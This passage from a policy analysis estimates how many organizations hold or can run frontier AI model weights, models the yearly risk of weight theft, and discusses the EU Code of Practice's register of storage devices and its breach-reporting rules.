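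Oracle and CoreWeave were on OpenAI's published list of suppliers in July 2025. They probably still host some of its models, but no public source shows that Astra is in their data centres. CoreWeave might also have operational access, if OpenAI accepted its standard managed Kubernetes service. CoreWeave's landlords count here as one organization because their names and number are unknown.

| Organization | Legal right | Physical custody | Operational access |
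|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes (stated) | Possible (inferred) | Yes (stated) |
| Microsoft | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) |
| Amazon | Yes (stated) | Yes (documented) | Yes (documented) |
| Google | Possible (inferred) | Likely (inferred) | Possible (inferred) |
| CoreWeave | None known | Likely (inferred) | Possible (inferred) |
| Oracle | None known | Likely (inferred) | None known |
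| CoreWeave's landlords | None known | Possible (inferred) | None known |

OpenAI's physical custody of its own weights is uncertain because it rents much of its computing capacity. It may well keep a copy on servers in a building it controls, but it has not said so.

| Total for Astra | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right (L) | 3 | 4 |
| Physical custody (C) | 2 | 7 |
| Operational access (O) | 3 | 5 |
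| Custody and operational access (C ∩ O) | 2 | 5 |
| Any of the three (L ∪ C ∪ O) | 3 | 7 |

Between three and five organizations therefore hold usable weights for Astra. The low figure is well supported. The high figure could rise to six if Oracle is the unnamed cloud company in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, but it would not change if that company is Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The number of organizations with physical custody is much less certain, because it depends on a supplier list that is more than a year old and on unnamed property firms.

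### Adding the other cases

The same method can be applied to the wider question of how many organizations can run at least one of the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The table starts with Astra, and each later row adds only organizations not already counted.

| Models added | O, low | O, high | C, low | C, high | New organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | Those listed above |
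| Claude | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | Anthropic, and SpaceX as a host |
| Gemini | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | Google, which the high figures already include |
| Apple's Cloud Pro and the reported copy of Gemini | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | Apple |
| Claude Gov | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | A defence contractor |
| o3 at Los Alamos | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None, because o3 is no longer a frontier model |
| **Total** | **5** | **8** | **4** | **10** | |

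SpaceX counts toward custody but not operational access because it only hosts Claude. It would count toward both if the question also covered its own Grok models. There is good evidence that Apple has operational access to Cloud Pro, but it is uncertain whether Cloud Pro is a frontier model, so Apple is included only in the high figures. The defence contractor may no longer belong in the count, because the Pentagon expected to move its classified work off Claude by October. The high figure still includes the contractor in case nobody has deleted the files.

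Gemini on isolated Google Distributed Cloud could add the most organizations to the count, because every customer that installs it may hold the weights. The table excludes these customers because the number with a frontier Gemini model is not public.

Three developers' models have only five firm holders in total because some cloud companies host models from more than one developer. Amazon runs models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a thief who got into the accounts behind Bedrock might reach both developers' best models. Counting holders separately for each developer would include Amazon twice and hide that connection.

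### What the count is worth for risk

More holders mean more places to steal from, and a simple formula shows how quickly the risk could grow. Suppose that p_i is the chance that someone steals the weights from organization i in a given year. The chance that nobody does is 1 − p_i. If the events are independent, the chance that every holder gets through the year safely is the product of these terms, so the chance of at least one theft is

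1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

With three holders at 2 percent each, this gives 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent. Astra's high figure of five holders gives 9.6 percent, and ten holders give 18.3 percent. These results are a little below the simple sums of 6, 10 and 20 percent, because the sums count a year with two thefts twice.

Under the same formula, adding a partner as a fourth holder at 2 percent raises the yearly risk by 0.02 × 0.98³, or about 1.9 percentage points. A developer could weigh that increase against the revenue the partner would bring in.

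The 2 percent rate is invented. RAND counted one or two known leaks, far too few to support a yearly rate for any particular company, and companies may not know about or disclose every theft. An error in the rate matters at least as much as an error in the number of holders. Three holders at 5 percent each have a combined risk of 14.3 percent, higher than that of five holders at 2 percent each.

Holders also differ in how secure they are. Suppose nine of ten holders each have a yearly risk of 0.5 percent and the tenth has a risk of 10 percent. The formula still applies and gives a combined risk of 14.0 percent. Removing one of the careful holders lowers this only to 13.5 percent, while removing the careless one lowers it to 4.4 percent. Either way nine holders remain, so the developer cannot tell from the count alone which partner to worry about.

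Published safety policies are a weak guide to which holder is careless. Stelling and colleagues scored these policies from 34 percent for Anthropic down to 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, but protection against theft was only one part of the score. They assessed only AI developers, so the scores don't cover landlords or companies like CoreWeave.

The other weak assumption is that holders are independent. They share suppliers, and many use Nvidia's accelerators, Intel's processors and the same open-source software for serving models. They can also share buildings. When Google rents capacity from CoreWeave and sells it on to OpenAI, a single break-in could count as a theft from three organizations.

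Suppose that each of ten holders still has a 2 percent yearly risk of theft, but one percentage point of it comes from a flaw that would expose them all together. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 − 0.99 × (0.98/0.99)¹⁰, or about 10.6 percent, well below the 18.3 percent for independent holders. However, the shared flaw would let thieves steal from every holder in the same year, and moving the model from one partner to another does not reduce that part of the risk.

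A group trying to steal Astra will also look for the easiest way in, so adding a well-protected partner may add almost no risk, while adding a poorly protected one may attract attackers who would otherwise have given up. A holder's p_i therefore depends partly on who the other holders are, which a list of separate percentages can't show.

Better numbers would have to come from shared records of attacks and from audits. The experts that Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh. They also judged incident sharing to be among the ten most cost-effective areas. If companies pooled reports of attempted thefts, researchers could at least estimate an average rate, and audits would show which holders were likely to be above it.

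### The EU's register of devices and locations

Developers may already hold the best data for an official count. In 2025 the European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI has signed the code. According to the European Commission, its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

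Under the chapter's text, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, signatories should keep a secure internal register of "all devices and locations where model parameters are stored" for models whose weights they have not released. The stated aim is to account for every stored copy. Under supporting measures in the same appendix, they should also set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, encrypt stored weights with keys kept in a security chip, decrypt the weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and regularly inspect data centres for unauthorized people or devices.

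A regulator could use such a register to count the organizations with custody. Suppose the register for one model lists 600 storage devices at 20 sites. Microsoft operates nine of the sites, Amazon seven and CoreWeave four, and CoreWeave leases its buildings from three property firms. The regulator could count the devices and sites directly, and would find three organizations with custody as operators. Lease terms would show whether any of the landlords control access to the server rooms, which could raise the total to six.

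The register would reveal much less about operational access, because a list of disks does not show which accounts can obtain the decryption key. Another part of the code partly addresses this by calling for signatories to authorize by name the people and software that can reach unreleased weights, and to check that list at least every six months. A regulator could make a fair count of O by comparing the register and this list with the records of the key management system, but it would need the contracts to count L.

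The register would also omit running copies, since it covers only stored weights. A site listed once could be running thousands of copies. This does not affect the number of organizations, but it would matter to an inspector judging how much a technician at the site could access.

The register's entries for partners would be the least reliable. For a model on Bedrock, a developer could record only what Amazon reports about the copies, and for a classified network, little more than the delivery. The code also lets a signatory replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, so a developer could use an alternative to the register if it could justify the choice.

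The European Commission does not automatically receive any of this information. Before selling a model, a signatory gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report that describes the model's security measures and explains any substitutions. The signatory updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The report need not include the register, and the signatory may redact whatever its country's national security law requires it to, which could remove the classified sites.

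The AI Office would have to ask for this information. The code requires signatories to track their processes and measures so that they can show compliance on request. *Article 91* of the AI Act separately lets the European Commission request documents and information from a developer if it gives the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as the mildest of three escalating powers. The others let the office obtain access to a model for evaluation and require the developer to reduce a risk. All three took effect on August 2, 2026, along with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter.

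The code's reporting rules could also reveal thefts. A signatory that knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to send an initial report. Such breaches include unauthorized access to securely stored weights, even if nobody copied them. A few years of these reports would provide the first real evidence about p_i, though only for breaches that developers and their hosts noticed.

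### How long a count stays useful

The number of organizations holding models of a given capability matters only until a model that anyone can download reaches that capability. After that, anyone can hold such a model, and a thief has little reason to steal the older private one. Publication cannot be undone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that sites like Hugging Face can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but that a determined person can still find a saved copy.

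Downloadable models are months behind the best private ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best private models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Cybersecurity is one of the main reasons to worry about stolen weights, so the longer estimate is safer for deciding how long to guard a model.

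A short gap reduces the risk that matters, which is theft before a downloadable model catches up. The table counts only those thefts, using the same 2 percent yearly rate spread evenly over the year.

| Holders | Gap of 3 months | Gap of 7 months | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 11.1% | 18.3% |

Ten holders with a three-month gap are less risky than three holders with a one-year gap. By the same reasoning, a developer could let only two or three organizations run a new model for the first few months and add the rest later, so that most of the extra copies would appear when the model was no longer worth stealing.

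The EU's code contains a similar time limit. A signatory no longer has to follow the security commitment, including the register, for a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. The code does not specify which capabilities to compare, so a developer could argue that the commitment no longer applied because a downloadable model had better general scores, even if the developer's own model was still better at finding security flaws.

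The gap could be longer than three months in practice. Raschka compared Kimi with private models on public sale, but these do not always include the strongest models. According to Tunguz, Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted companies. Models that developers keep for their own use may be even further ahead. A stolen copy could also help a rival for longer than its benchmark scores suggest, because the rival can learn something from the weights about how the developer built the model.

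The supply of open models may not continue on the same terms either. Tunguz wrote that the Chinese developer Z.ai released a smaller model under a permissive licence on August 26, 2026, and two days later attached a review to its flagship, with a $10 billion revenue threshold for companies that host it. Such a condition restricts who has a legal right to the model, but it would not stop someone who already had the files from running them, so it would slow the largest cloud companies more than a criminal. If leading developers stopped publishing their weights, the gap would grow with every new private model, and the number of organizations holding each one would matter for much longer.
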